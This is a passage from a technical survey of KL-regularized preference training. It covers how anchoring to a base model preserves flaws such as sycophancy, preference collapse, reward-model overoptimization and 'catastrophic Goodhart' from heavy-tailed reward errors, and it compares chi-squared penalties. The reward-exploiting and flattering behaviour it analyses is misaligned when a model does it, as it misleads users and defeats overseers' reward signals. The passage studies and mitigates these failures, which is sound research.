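The penalty multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(−λ/β), which cancels an increase by a factor of m₁/m₀. If training would have reduced agreement without the penalty, λ is zero and the policy stays the same. The result is the policy closest in KL divergence to the ordinary optimum among those that agree no more often than the base.

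With this correction, the trained model shows a flaw no more often than the base does. If the base agrees with a false belief 30% of the time and the reward favours agreement, the corrected model still agrees 30% of the time. Reducing that to 3% would take a further penalty of about 2.6β.

The correction needs a reliable way to detect agreement during training. Users often imply a belief without stating it, and a response can endorse that belief just through what it mentions. If the detector misses such cases, the model has a new error to exploit. Shapira and colleagues did not test the correction in training, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling by subtracting an agreement score from the reward.

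The ceiling also depends on which model serves as the reference. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) found that pretrained models almost never follow misleading cues in a prompt. In a model with a public checkpoint from each stage of training, the share of known answers that a cue could overturn rose from 5.3% before supervised fine-tuning to 57.7% after it. If the fine-tuned model is the reference, the anchor would hold later training near the higher rate, and returning to 5.3% would take a Δ/β of about 3.2. The pretrained networks already showed traces of the same internal pattern, but fine-tuning made it three to five times stronger.

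### Responses that the base never gives

Under a reverse KL penalty, a response with zero probability in the base model keeps zero probability after training. Training anchored this way therefore cannot correct a flaw if correcting it requires a response that the base never gives.

Very small base probabilities are a softer limit. With rewards between 0 and 1, training can multiply a response's odds by at most e^(1/β). A response with a base probability of one in a million can reach 50% if β is 0.072 or lower. At one in 10²⁰, β must be 0.022 or lower. This calculation assumes that the reward is known. A learner that has to sample a response to discover its reward will, in practice, never sample one with a base probability of one in 10²⁰.

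*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference model gives every response a positive probability, the regularized optimum does too. The paper presents this as a safeguard against loss of variety, but it also means that no finite penalty removes a flaw completely. A flaw reduced to 0.1% of responses still appears about 1,000 times in a million.

GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum of the forward KL objective can give some probability to responses outside the base model's range if they earn the highest reward. But the objective does not determine how to divide that probability among those responses.

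An overconfident reference can also disrupt training before it reaches any optimum. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) describes an experiment with a reference policy whose average action achieved 60% of the best performance. The researchers kept that average fixed and narrowed the spread of actions around it. As the spread approached zero, the reference left almost no probability for better actions, the penalty and its gradients exploded, training became unstable, and performance fell.

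### Matching the raters' preferences

People often disagree about which response is better, and a model can misrepresent their preferences even if the reward is correct. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes preference matching as the standard. If 60% of raters prefer A to B, a matching model gives A 60% of the time when it chooses between the two.

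Under the Bradley–Terry model, the correct reward for A is then higher by log 1.5. The regularized optimum multiplies the base's odds of A by 1.5^(1/β), so the result depends on the base as well as the raters:

| β | Base gives A 10% of the time | Base gives A 50% of the time | Base gives A 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 60% | 93% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 69% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 87% | 98% | 99.8% |

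At β = 1, the model matches the raters only if the base gives each answer equally often. If the base gives A 10% of the time, β must be about 0.16 for the model to match them. If the base gives A 90% of the time, no positive β works, because training can only raise the odds of A further. Because the same β applies to every prompt, tuning it cannot remove the bias in general.

Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, in which the base gives one of the two responses almost no probability, preference collapse. The minority view, or even the majority view, then disappears. They show that other penalties in the same family, the f-divergences, also carry over the base's preference. Stopping training early can reduce the effect but does not change the biased target.

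To check how lopsided real base models are, researchers sampled two responses to each prompt. The base's relative probabilities were often close to 0 or 1, while those implied by the reward model were more evenly spread. Differences in length may explain much of this, since the probability of a text tends to fall exponentially with its length. That makes these probabilities a weaker guide to the base's opinions, because a base may give one long answer a tiny probability and still express the same view often, in thousands of other wordings.

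Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for variety, −log π(y|x), which makes the optimum proportional to e^r and independent of the base. Applying the bonus to all possible text would also reward gibberish, so the practical version uses it only for responses that are reasonably likely under the base and keeps the KL penalty for the rest.

Xiao and colleagues tested this version on Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, two open models from Meta, with a public dataset of 112,000 training examples. They measured the KL divergence between each trained model's preferences over pairs of responses and those of the reward model. At β = 1 it fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT, so most of the mismatch remained. The Llama responses also grew from an average of 108 tokens to 254, and their perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, rose from 4.82 to 5.64.

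Matching the raters' preferences suits questions of taste or opinion, where the minority's answer is legitimate, better than it suits questions with a right answer. If 60% of raters prefer the correct answer to a factual question, a model that matches them is needlessly wrong the other 40% of the time, and if 60% prefer flattery, it flatters 60% of the time.

Other researchers choose different targets. Sinha and colleagues want each outcome to appear in proportion to its reward, which they achieve by dividing the reward by the outcome's current probability. GX-Chen and colleagues want all sufficiently good responses to be equally likely. Their method gives each good response y the reward

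r(z) + β( log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y) ),

where z is a good response that the base finds likely. The extra term cancels the base's preference among good responses. If the base favours one good response over another by 9 to 1, then at β = 0.1 the rarer one earns a bonus of 0.22. This can rescue good answers that the base neglects, but it does nothing about a flaw that passes the test for a good response.

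### Anchoring to mostly poor data

Offline reinforcement learning faced a similar problem earlier. Most methods there keep the policy close to the behaviour recorded in the data, so the quality of that behaviour limits how well the policy performs.

In *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2021) trained policies for two simulated walking robots with conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated value of actions outside the data. Each dataset had a million samples, a mix of expert and random behaviour. Performance fell as the share of random behaviour rose from 50% to 90%.

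Hong, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Uniform Sampling*, studied more extreme mixtures, in which as little as 1% of the recorded runs came from a competent policy. When poor runs dominated, leading algorithms barely improved on the average performance in the data. Hong and colleagues then gave more weight to the better parts of the data, which moved the anchor toward good behaviour. Across 72 unbalanced datasets and three algorithms, this reweighting generally produced better policies than weighting all the data equally.

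The log-odds formula suggests why so few good examples are a problem. If good actions make up 1% of the reference behaviour, Δ/β must reach 4.6 just to bring them to 50%. But the anchor was probably not the only cause of the mediocre policies, because poor data also make the reward estimates less accurate, and Hong and colleagues got better results when they reweighted the whole training objective than when they reweighted only the penalty.

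### Base-model biases that persist through training

Recent experiments have compared models that started from different bases and received the same training. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) used a psychology test in which a speaker has to comment on someone's disappointing cake. The researchers estimated from a model's choice of words how much weight it gives to being informative, being kind and appearing to have the right motives.

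Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two preference datasets, with both DPO and PPO. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. Qwen gave more weight to information than Llama did throughout, and the choice of base model mattered more than the dataset or the training method. The exception was the balance between information and kindness that a speaker tries to project, which PPO brought to about the same level in all four combinations of model and dataset. Each run passed through the data only once, and the study did not isolate the effect of the anchor, so longer or less constrained training might have brought the models closer together.

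The reward model can carry the same biases as the base, because developers usually build it from a pretrained language model too. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models based on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They scored every token in each model's vocabulary as a one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Llama-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while Gemma-based models favoured words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The pretrained Llama and Gemma models showed the same difference in the probabilities they assigned to words.

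Christian and colleagues then trained new reward models from the two bases with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. In runs of different sizes, substantially reducing the gap took about 100,000 comparisons or more. Reward models based on Qwen still differed from both others after 100,000.

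These differences in values show how a base can influence its own correction, though they are not necessarily flaws. If the reward model comes from the same base as the policy, it may penalize a bias they share only a little or not at all. Δ is then close to zero, and the bias survives at any β. Christian and colleagues also examined Gemma and Llama reward models that other researchers had trained with an extra penalty to preserve the base's ability to generate text. A large gap remained between the Gemma and Llama models after more than 630,000 comparisons. The extra penalty may have helped preserve the bias, but no experiment has separated its effect from that of the base.

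## How much reward does each unit of divergence buy in experiments?

In most experiments, the first few nats of KL divergence from the base model bring the largest gains. After that, the proxy reward (the learned score that training optimises) keeps rising roughly with the square root of the divergence, while true quality levels off and often falls. Few experiments vary the amount of data as well as the divergence, so there is only indirect evidence of how many examples an anchor saves.

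### How to draw a reward-against-KL curve

Researchers train several policies, each with a different β, or train one policy and save copies during training. They sample responses from each policy, estimate its divergence from the base, and measure its proxy reward and gold reward. The gold reward is a closer measure of true quality than the proxy, such as ratings from humans or scores from a much larger reward model. The frontier is the highest gold reward that any policy reaches at each divergence.

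If training finds the regularized optimum exactly, it ends where the slope of the proxy curve equals β. Moving farther from the base raises the regularized objective only while each additional nat adds more than β to the proxy reward. At β = 0.1, training therefore ends where the proxy reward is rising by 0.1 per nat. The gold reward may be rising more slowly at that point, or already falling.

### The square-root ceiling

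Suppose that the base's responses to a prompt have average reward μ and that very high rewards are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. In formal terms, the rewards have sub-Gaussian tails: E_ref[exp(t(r − μ))] ≤ exp(t²σ²/2) for every t > 0. Every policy then satisfies

E_π[r] − μ ≤ σ√(2 KL(π‖π_ref)).

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, give a short proof that the gain is at most σ√(2 KL). By a standard inequality, the average of any function f under π is at most KL(π‖π_ref) + log E_ref[e^f]. With f = t(r − μ), this limits the gain to KL/t + tσ²/2, which is smallest at t = √(2 KL)/σ. They trace the square root to Daniel Russo and James Zou's 2016 work on selection bias, and cite Youssef Mroueh's 2024 analysis of the trade-off between reward and divergence in language models.

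A divergence of half a nat can raise the average reward by at most σ, two nats by 2σ and eight nats by 4σ, so doubling the limit takes four times the divergence. If the rewards are exactly normal, the regularized optimum reaches this limit, with a gain of σ²/β at a divergence of σ²/(2β²). The limit does not hold for rewards with heavier tails. It also applies separately to the proxy and gold rewards, so a proxy reward close to its limit does not imply a high gold reward.

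Best-of-n sampling produces a curve without any training. If no two responses tie, it multiplies the probability density of each response by nU^(n−1), where U is again the share of the base's responses that score no higher. The divergence is the average logarithm of this factor, which works out to

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The table compares the ceiling with the average gain from best-of-n when the rewards are normal and known exactly. Gains are in units of σ.

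| Samples, n | Divergence (nats) | Ceiling on the gain | Gain from best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.67 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.69 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.44 | 3.24 |

Best-of-n achieves over 90% of the largest possible gain at each of these divergences. When the base often repeats the same response, the formula gives only an upper bound on the divergence. In the earlier example with one good answer and one flawed answer, a policy that always gives the good answer is 2.30 nats from the base, but the formula gives 3.62 nats at n = 100.

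### The gold-model experiments of 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, set the pattern for later work. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these comparisons and kept the rest for validation. The policies were GPT-3 models after supervised fine-tuning, mostly with 1.2 billion parameters.

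Gao and colleagues set the base's average gold reward to zero and fitted two curves. With d = √KL, and with a and b as fitted constants, they are

best-of-n: gold reward = d(a − b d),

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(a − b log d).

(The constants a and b are written α and β in the paper, but that β is not an anchor strength.) The best-of-n formula equals a√KL − b KL, a square-root gain minus a loss proportional to the divergence. It peaks at d = a/(2b), where the loss cancels half of the gain. The policy is no better than the base at four times the peak's KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak.

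Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula cannot hold very close to the base model, because its slope in d becomes infinite there and the square-root ceiling requires a finite slope.

One of their examples, which used a proxy with 12 million parameters, shows the decline. The prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 samples, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. From 100 to 1,000 samples, the top-scoring sample was a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Single prompts follow the average trend only loosely, and at 30,000 samples the top-scoring sample was an answer about a pothole,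 with a slightly higher gold score than "A sponge".

Random noise in the proxy does not explain the decline. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent normal noise, the gold gain is a fixed fraction of the proxy gain:

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)).

This has the same form as a shrinkage weight. Such noise slows the rise in gold reward but never makes it fall. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to responses unlike the proxy's training data, for which its scores no longer match quality. The fall was smaller with larger proxies. In reinforcement learning, one value of the coefficient *a* fitted proxies of every size, while the coefficient *b* decreased smoothly as the proxies grew.

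Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold reward than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training, but gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence for both.

### Does the penalty improve the frontier?

Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning with no KL penalty. In a separate experiment, they varied the penalty's weight, using a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy reward but did not measurably raise the gold reward. Runs with different penalties followed the same curve of gold reward against divergence, and those with stronger penalties settled earlier on it. The penalty therefore had the same effect on gold reward as early stopping.

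This result suggests that an anchor helps by limiting how far the policy moves, not by improving its responses at a given distance. A developer who can measure quality reliably could get the same benefit by stopping training when quality peaks. Without reliable measurements, the developer needs another way to choose the distance.

Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be very sensitive to training settings. Even the runs without a KL penalty had a moving anchor, because the training algorithm, PPO, limits how far each update moves from a recent policy. The researchers note that this indirect restraint seemed to cause less over-optimization than the explicit penalty, and they do not know why.

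Reinforcement learning also used much more divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the two methods looked much more similar, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold reward. The divergence at which one method peaks is therefore a poor guide to where another should stop.

### The same curve in direct alignment

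DPO and related methods produce similar curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) replaced the gold reward with the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to a human one. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. A correction for response length changed the frontier but did not prevent over-optimization, and may have made it worse.

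*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) explains why the anchor in DPO can fail. Close to the base, part of the DPO loss acts much like a KL penalty. But DPO computes its loss only on a fixed dataset, so once the policy has moved away from the base, the loss no longer restrains it properly and can shift probability toward responses nobody has compared. In an example with four actions, DPO's implicit penalty pulled in nearly the same direction as the true KL penalty when β was large. As β shrank, the directions diverged and could even become opposed.

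The remedy multiplies the loss on each comparison by a weight. To compute the weight, the current policy's probability of each response is divided by the base's, and the two ratios are multiplied together, with a cap to keep a few comparisons from dominating. Comparisons lose influence as the policy becomes unlikely to give their responses, so training slows down by itself.

Nguyen and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.2-3B on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and their summaries. A gold reward model supplied the preferences. At β = 0.01, most existing methods peaked after 30–40% of the data and then got worse as the divergence grew. The weighted version settled at a √KL of about 5.5 (a KL of about 30 nats) without a decline. At β = 0.1, it moved farther from the base than the other methods and had a higher win rate. The same β can therefore produce very different distances from the base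 in different algorithms, and a weaker effective anchor is not always worse.

As training continues, the policy both sees more comparisons and moves farther from the base, so these curves cannot separate the two effects. The decline after the early peak may not come from the remaining comparisons themselves.

### A different algorithm with the same objective

Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, tested whether a more principled treatment of the penalty improves the trade-off. Their method, KLQ, rearranges the closed-form solution for each token to express the value of choosing a token as β log(π/π_ref) plus the value of the text so far, then fits this sum to the observed returns by least squares. They compared KLQ with PPO using Pythia-1B, a small open research model, on TL;DR and an Anthropic dataset of conversations.

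The two methods reached very similar rewards at similar divergences across a range of β values. Brown and colleagues attribute most of the differences to noise. The curves plot reward from the reward model used in training, applied to new prompts, so they cannot show when true quality began to fall.

GPT-4o mini preferred KLQ's responses at every β. Each comparison used only 32 prompts, with the responses shown in both orders, so the margins are uncertain. Still, the result shows how two policies can look the same on a reward-against-KL curve and differ when another judge compares their responses.

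### An entropy bonus in place of an anchor

An entropy bonus, like the one Xiao and colleagues used, adds −α log π(y|x) to the reward, where α is the bonus's weight. Without a KL penalty as well, the optimal policy loses the base model's preferences, including its flaws, but also the base's information about which text makes sense.

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, compared this entropy bonus with a KL penalty on TL;DR. They used Pythia models of three sizes, a KL weight of 0.05, and entropy weights from 0.01 to 0.5. They divided the bonus by response length because a model could otherwise increase it just by writing longer summaries. GPT-4o mini compared the models' summaries with reference summaries.

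| Model size | KL penalty, learning rate 10⁻⁶ | Entropy bonus, learning rate 10⁻⁶ | Entropy bonus, lower learning rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | Stable | Over-optimized | Stable at 10⁻⁷ |
| 2.8 billion | Stable | Over-optimized | Over-optimized at 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 6.9 billion | Stable | Over-optimized | Stable at 10⁻⁷ |

The entropy bonus made little difference in the stable run with the smallest model, since training with an entropy weight of zero worked about as well. In runs that over-optimized, the bonus grew during training.

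Çağatan and Akgün explain the difference by how each term responds to drift. As the policy moves away from the base, the KL penalty grows and pulls it back. The entropy bonus also grows when the policy gives less probable responses, but it adds to the reward and so encourages more drift. Even when PPO's updates were restricted with a clipping range of 10⁻⁴ instead of the usual 0.2, the 2.8-billion-parameter model kept drifting and eventually over-optimized.

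Reversing the sign of the bonus, so that training favoured low entropy, prevented over-optimization in the smallest model at weights of 0.05 and 0.1. No weight prevented it in the 2.8-billion-parameter model, which over-optimized at divergences similar to those where the other two models remained stable. A safe divergence for one model may therefore be too large for another. The experiment used one random seed per setting, so the odd result for the middle-sized model is hard to interpret.

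The consistent failures at the higher learning rate are better evidence that an entropy bonus cannot simply replace an anchor, and they support Xiao and colleagues' decision to keep a KL penalty alongside their bonus. The experiment does not show that the KL penalty gives a higher gold reward at the same divergence, so it does not contradict the early-stopping result.

### Estimators that change the anchor

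The simplest estimate of the KL divergence, K1, is the log-ratio log(π/π_ref) of each sampled response. Another common estimate, K3, computes ρ − 1 − log ρ for each token, where ρ = π_ref/π. K3 is never negative and is usually less noisy. Both give the correct divergence on average, but either can still push training in the wrong direction.

A change in the model's parameters affects the average log-ratio in two ways. It changes the log-ratio of each response and how often the model gives that response. The first effect averages exactly zero because the probabilities must add up to one, so only the second changes the average. Subtracting K1 from the reward accounts for this second effect. Adding K1 to the training loss and letting software differentiate it accounts only for the first, which adds noise and doesn't anchor the model to its base, whatever the value of β.

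Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) worked out the consequences for both estimates in *A Comedy of Estimators*. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with automatically checked answers, using β values from 0.05 to 1.

| Estimate | Where it enters | Average effect on training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | Correct reverse KL penalty | Stable |
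| K1 | Loss | No penalty | Often unstable |
| K3 | Reward | Biased penalty | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 | Loss | Forward KL penalty for each token | Stable |

GRPO, a popular algorithm for tasks with checkable answers, normally puts K3 in the loss. This is stable, but it applies a different anchor, the forward KL, under which flawed answers disappear more slowly as β falls.

Shah and colleagues compared the two stable versions, K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss, at β = 0.05. With K1 in the reward, Qwen scored 6% higher on mathematics and 19% higher on science questions outside the training task. Llama scored 16% and 4% higher. Smaller values of β gave better results with both versions, as the theory of regularization bias predicts when the reward is reliable.

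In another experiment, the model trained on responses written by older versions of itself, a common way to save time in large runs. Training was unstable without a penalty, but either of these versions of the penalty stabilised it at β = 0.005. An anchor can help the optimizer even when the reward is correct. Curves comparing finished policies may not show this benefit.

### Length and local changes

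Even an accurate KL estimate can be hard to interpret, because a response's divergence is the sum of its tokens' divergences and so grows with length. A shift of 0.02 nats per token adds up to about 1 nat in a 53-token summary, the maximum length in Çağatan and Akgün's experiment, and to about 20 nats in a 1,024-token solution, the maximum in Shah and colleagues' main experiments. A policy that learns to write longer responses can therefore move farther from its base without changing more at each token. The formula for best-of-n's divergence contains only n, so it doesn't depend on response length.

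A small measured KL can also hide a serious change on rare prompts, because it is an average over prompts. Suppose a policy matches its base on 999 of 1,000 prompts, but on the last one always gives a response that has a probability of one in a million under the base. The divergence on that prompt is 13.8 nats, but the average is only 0.014.

The same problem occurs within a response. If training raises the probability of the word "not" at one point from 5% to 95%, the meaning may reverse, but the change adds only 2.65 nats of divergence. Thousands of harmless changes in wording can add far more. Gao and colleagues make the general point that some changes increase the divergence without affecting either reward, while small, well-targeted ones can alter behaviour substantially.

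### Varying the data as well as the distance

Most of these curves hold the amount of data fixed, so they can show how far to optimise against a given reward model but not how many examples the anchor saves. Gao and colleagues partly fill this gap by varying the number of comparisons used to train their proxy reward models. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance, and optimising against them raised the gold reward only slightly. Above that threshold, more data raised the gold reward and reduced over-optimisation.

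Training on new comparisons improved the proxies far more than repeated training on old ones. Guessing gives a validation loss of 0.693. The proxies averaged 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four passes over the same comparisons, and 0.655 after one pass over 8,000 distinct ones. Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how a and b depend on the amount of data.

Their formula suggests a benefit from collecting data in stages. If a developer covers the distance d in k equal steps, training a new reward model on fresh comparisons before each, and a and b stay the same, the final gold reward is b d log k higher than with a single step. They did not test this, and it cannot hold for very large k, because each step would then be short and the formula fails at short distances.

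Aouad and colleagues studied data and distance together. In their theoretical model, each response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward, and a fraction p of all responses suits any given prompt. A learner sees M comparisons and may move at most K nats from the base. Its average gain over the base is at most

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The limit K comes from the square-root ceiling. The other limit holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The learner knows nothing about the rest, so on average it can't do better than picking the best of those 2pM.

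Large gains therefore require very large amounts of data. The minimum is about 45/p comparisons to reach 3σ, 1,490/p to reach 4σ and 134,000/p to reach 5σ. These limits apply to every learner in the model, with or without an anchor. Aouad and colleagues construct datasets and policies that come within a constant factor of the limit, even when the labels are noisy.

They recommend a divergence budget that grows as log(pM). Each tenfold increase in data adds about 2.3 nats to the budget by the upper limit, or half that by their construction. If the proxy rewards are normal with standard deviation σ, this budget corresponds to β = σ/√(2 log(pM)). With p = 1, β falls only from 0.28σ at 600 comparisons to 0.20σ at 300,000. The worst-case theory instead lowers β in proportion to 1/√n, which would reduce it 22-fold over the same range. That theory measures how close a policy comes to the best one,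 whereas this model measures the gain over the base when adding data keeps revealing better responses.

Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters for the gold scores and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts from a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, then either applied best-of-n or reweighted the responses by exp(r/β), as in the regularized optimum. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward at any distance from the base model.

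This peak grew very slowly with the data. For the smallest proxy with best-of-n and noiseless labels, a line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A line in log M explained 99.0%, so the results for this proxy do not separate the predicted form from similar ones. The advantage of √(log M) was clearer for the larger proxies. When noise changed a third of the labels, the trend held with a slightly looser fit.

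These results are better evidence for the slow growth in reward than for the rule for choosing the divergence. Aouad and colleagues fitted the height of each peak, not the divergence at which it occurred. Best-of-8,192 reaches only 8.0 nats, while log M is 12.6 at 300,000 comparisons, so the search may have stopped short of the best divergence for the largest datasets. The experiments also reweighted fixed samples instead of training a policy. The theory explains why the gain levels off but not why it falls. Its proxy is the best possible estimate of the gold reward given the data, and optimising such an estimate does not reduce the gold reward on average.

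The model also assumes that the base's probabilities carry no information about reward. It therefore leaves out the main way a good base could save data, which is by making good responses common from the start.

To measure the data saving directly, researchers would need to train policies at several anchor strengths on datasets of several sizes, then compare how many examples each strength needs to reach the same gold reward. Gao and colleagues varied the data with no KL penalty, and Aouad and colleagues reported only the best result at each dataset size. Their experiments show that more data permits more useful optimisation, but neither group tested whether a fixed anchor reduces the number of examples needed from 1/ε² to 1/ε.

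## Does the anchor protect against a wrong reward?

The anchor protects only partly against a wrong reward. A KL penalty limits how often the trained model gives responses that are rare under its base, which keeps moderate errors in the reward from doing much harm. It does little against very large errors on very rare responses. A chi-squared penalty protects against those errors much better, but it also makes rare good responses harder to learn.

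### Why staying close should help

The usual argument for anchoring is that a learned reward is most accurate on responses like the base model's, so staying close to the base limits the damage from the reward's errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, call this the main purpose of the KL penalty.

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give a formal version by applying the inequality behind the square-root ceiling to h(y), the size of the reward model's error on response y. For every λ > 0,

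E_π[h] ≤ ( KL(π‖π_ref) + log E_ref[exp(λh)] ) / λ.

The second term depends only on the base and the reward model, so the limit on the average error grows only with the divergence. If h averages 0.1 under the base and has sub-Gaussian tails with a standard deviation of 0.1, a policy with a divergence of 2 nats from the base has an average error of at most 0.3.

Because of the exponential, a few rare but very large errors can make E_ref[exp(λh)] enormous or even infinite, and the limit is then too loose to be of much use.

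### A large change at a small divergence

Suppose that training leaves the policy unchanged 99% of the time and makes it give one particular response the other 1%. If the base's probability of that response, q, is far below 1%, the KL divergence is about 0.01 log(0.01/q) − 0.01. The chi-squared divergence,

χ²(π‖π_ref) = E_π[π(y)/π_ref(y)] − 1,

is about 0.01²/q. It grows in proportion to 1/q, while the KL divergence grows only with its logarithm.

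| Base probability of the response | KL divergence (nats) | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| One in a million | 0.08 | 100 |
| One in a billion | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| One in a trillion | 0.22 | 100,000,000 |

At β = 0.1, the KL penalty for the one-in-a-billion response is 0.015, so the change raises the regularized objective if the response scores at least 1.5 points above the average. If the reward model overrates that response by 1,000 points, the proxy reward rises by about 10 while true quality stays the same or falls.

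### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the base model's rewards are heavy-tailed with a finite average, a policy can have an average reward as high as you like while its KL divergence from the base is as small as you like. Heavy-tailed means that the probability of a reward above t shrinks more slowly, as t grows, than any exponential e^(−at) with a > 0.

The proof assigns a total probability of c/t to rewards above a threshold t, which adds about c or more to the average reward. It then raises t. The table uses c = 10 and compares a heavy tail, where the base model's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³, with a light tail, where that probability is e^(−t).

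| Threshold t | How often the policy exceeds it | KL cost with the heavy tail (nats) | KL cost with the light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 10.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can get the same gain while diverging less and less from the base, by exploiting rarer and larger errors. If true quality has light tails, it cannot rise much at such small divergences, so the proxy reward can grow without limit while quality stays at the base's level. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A stronger anchor doesn't help, because the normalising factor Z(x) is infinite at every β and the regularized objective has no maximum.

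Light tails remove this failure but do not by themselves guarantee good results. Kwa and colleagues also assume that the error is independent of true quality and that quality has no upper limit. They then prove that average quality grows without limit as β falls to zero. This happens because exp(r/β) splits into one factor for quality and one for the error, and under independence the error's factor does not affect the distribution of quality. Weakening the anchor then never lowers quality, so the anchor isn't needed to prevent over-optimization.

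It matters a great deal whether the error is independent of quality. In a variant of one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The reward is exact except on responses with a quality between −1 and 1, where it contains normal noise with a standard deviation of 2. The noise averages zero at every level of quality, but the highest rewards still come almost entirely from noise, so selecting for ever higher reward produces responses with a quality of at most about 1. Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence between error and quality also explains the over-optimization that Gao and colleagues measured.

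Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, for heavy-tailed scores. The smaller model's scores on random text looked roughly normal. The larger model, Starling 7B-alpha, gave ambiguous results on random text but roughly normal scores on 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. A search for inputs with extreme scores also found nothing dangerous, since producing the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would move a model about 13 nats from its base and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. However, the search covered a tiny part of the possible text, and light-tailed scores suggest but do not prove light-tailed errors.

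A model with a limited response length has finitely many responses, so its rewards cannot be heavy-tailed. The theorem still matters in practice when the largest errors are big enough to behave like a heavy tail over the range that training can reach. Clipping the reward prevents unbounded rewards but can introduce new errors. For example, a trading system would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a huge one if both were beyond the clipping limit.

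### What a chi-squared penalty guarantees

For the chi-squared divergence, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

E_π[h] ≤ √( (1 + χ²(π‖π_ref)) E_ref[h²] ).

This limit holds whenever the average squared error is finite, so it covers the heavy tail in the table. An error of 1,000 on a one-in-a-billion response adds 0.001 to E_ref[h²]. If the reward is otherwise exact, any policy with a chi-squared divergence of 1 has an average error of at most 0.045. This penalty can fail too, but only when the tail is so heavy that the average squared error is infinite.

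*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* turns this property into a training method, χPO, by changing one line of DPO. Let z = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) be the factor by which training has changed a response's probability. DPO represents the difference in reward between responses A and B as

β( log z_A − log z_B ),

while χPO uses

β( z_A + log z_A − z_B − log z_B )

and clips the result. The added z comes from a chi-squared penalty, which causes the much lower limit on probability increases described earlier, and the logarithm comes from a KL penalty of the same weight. The method keeps the KL part because a chi-squared penalty alone can set some probabilities to exactly zero, and the reward is then no longer recoverable from the policy.

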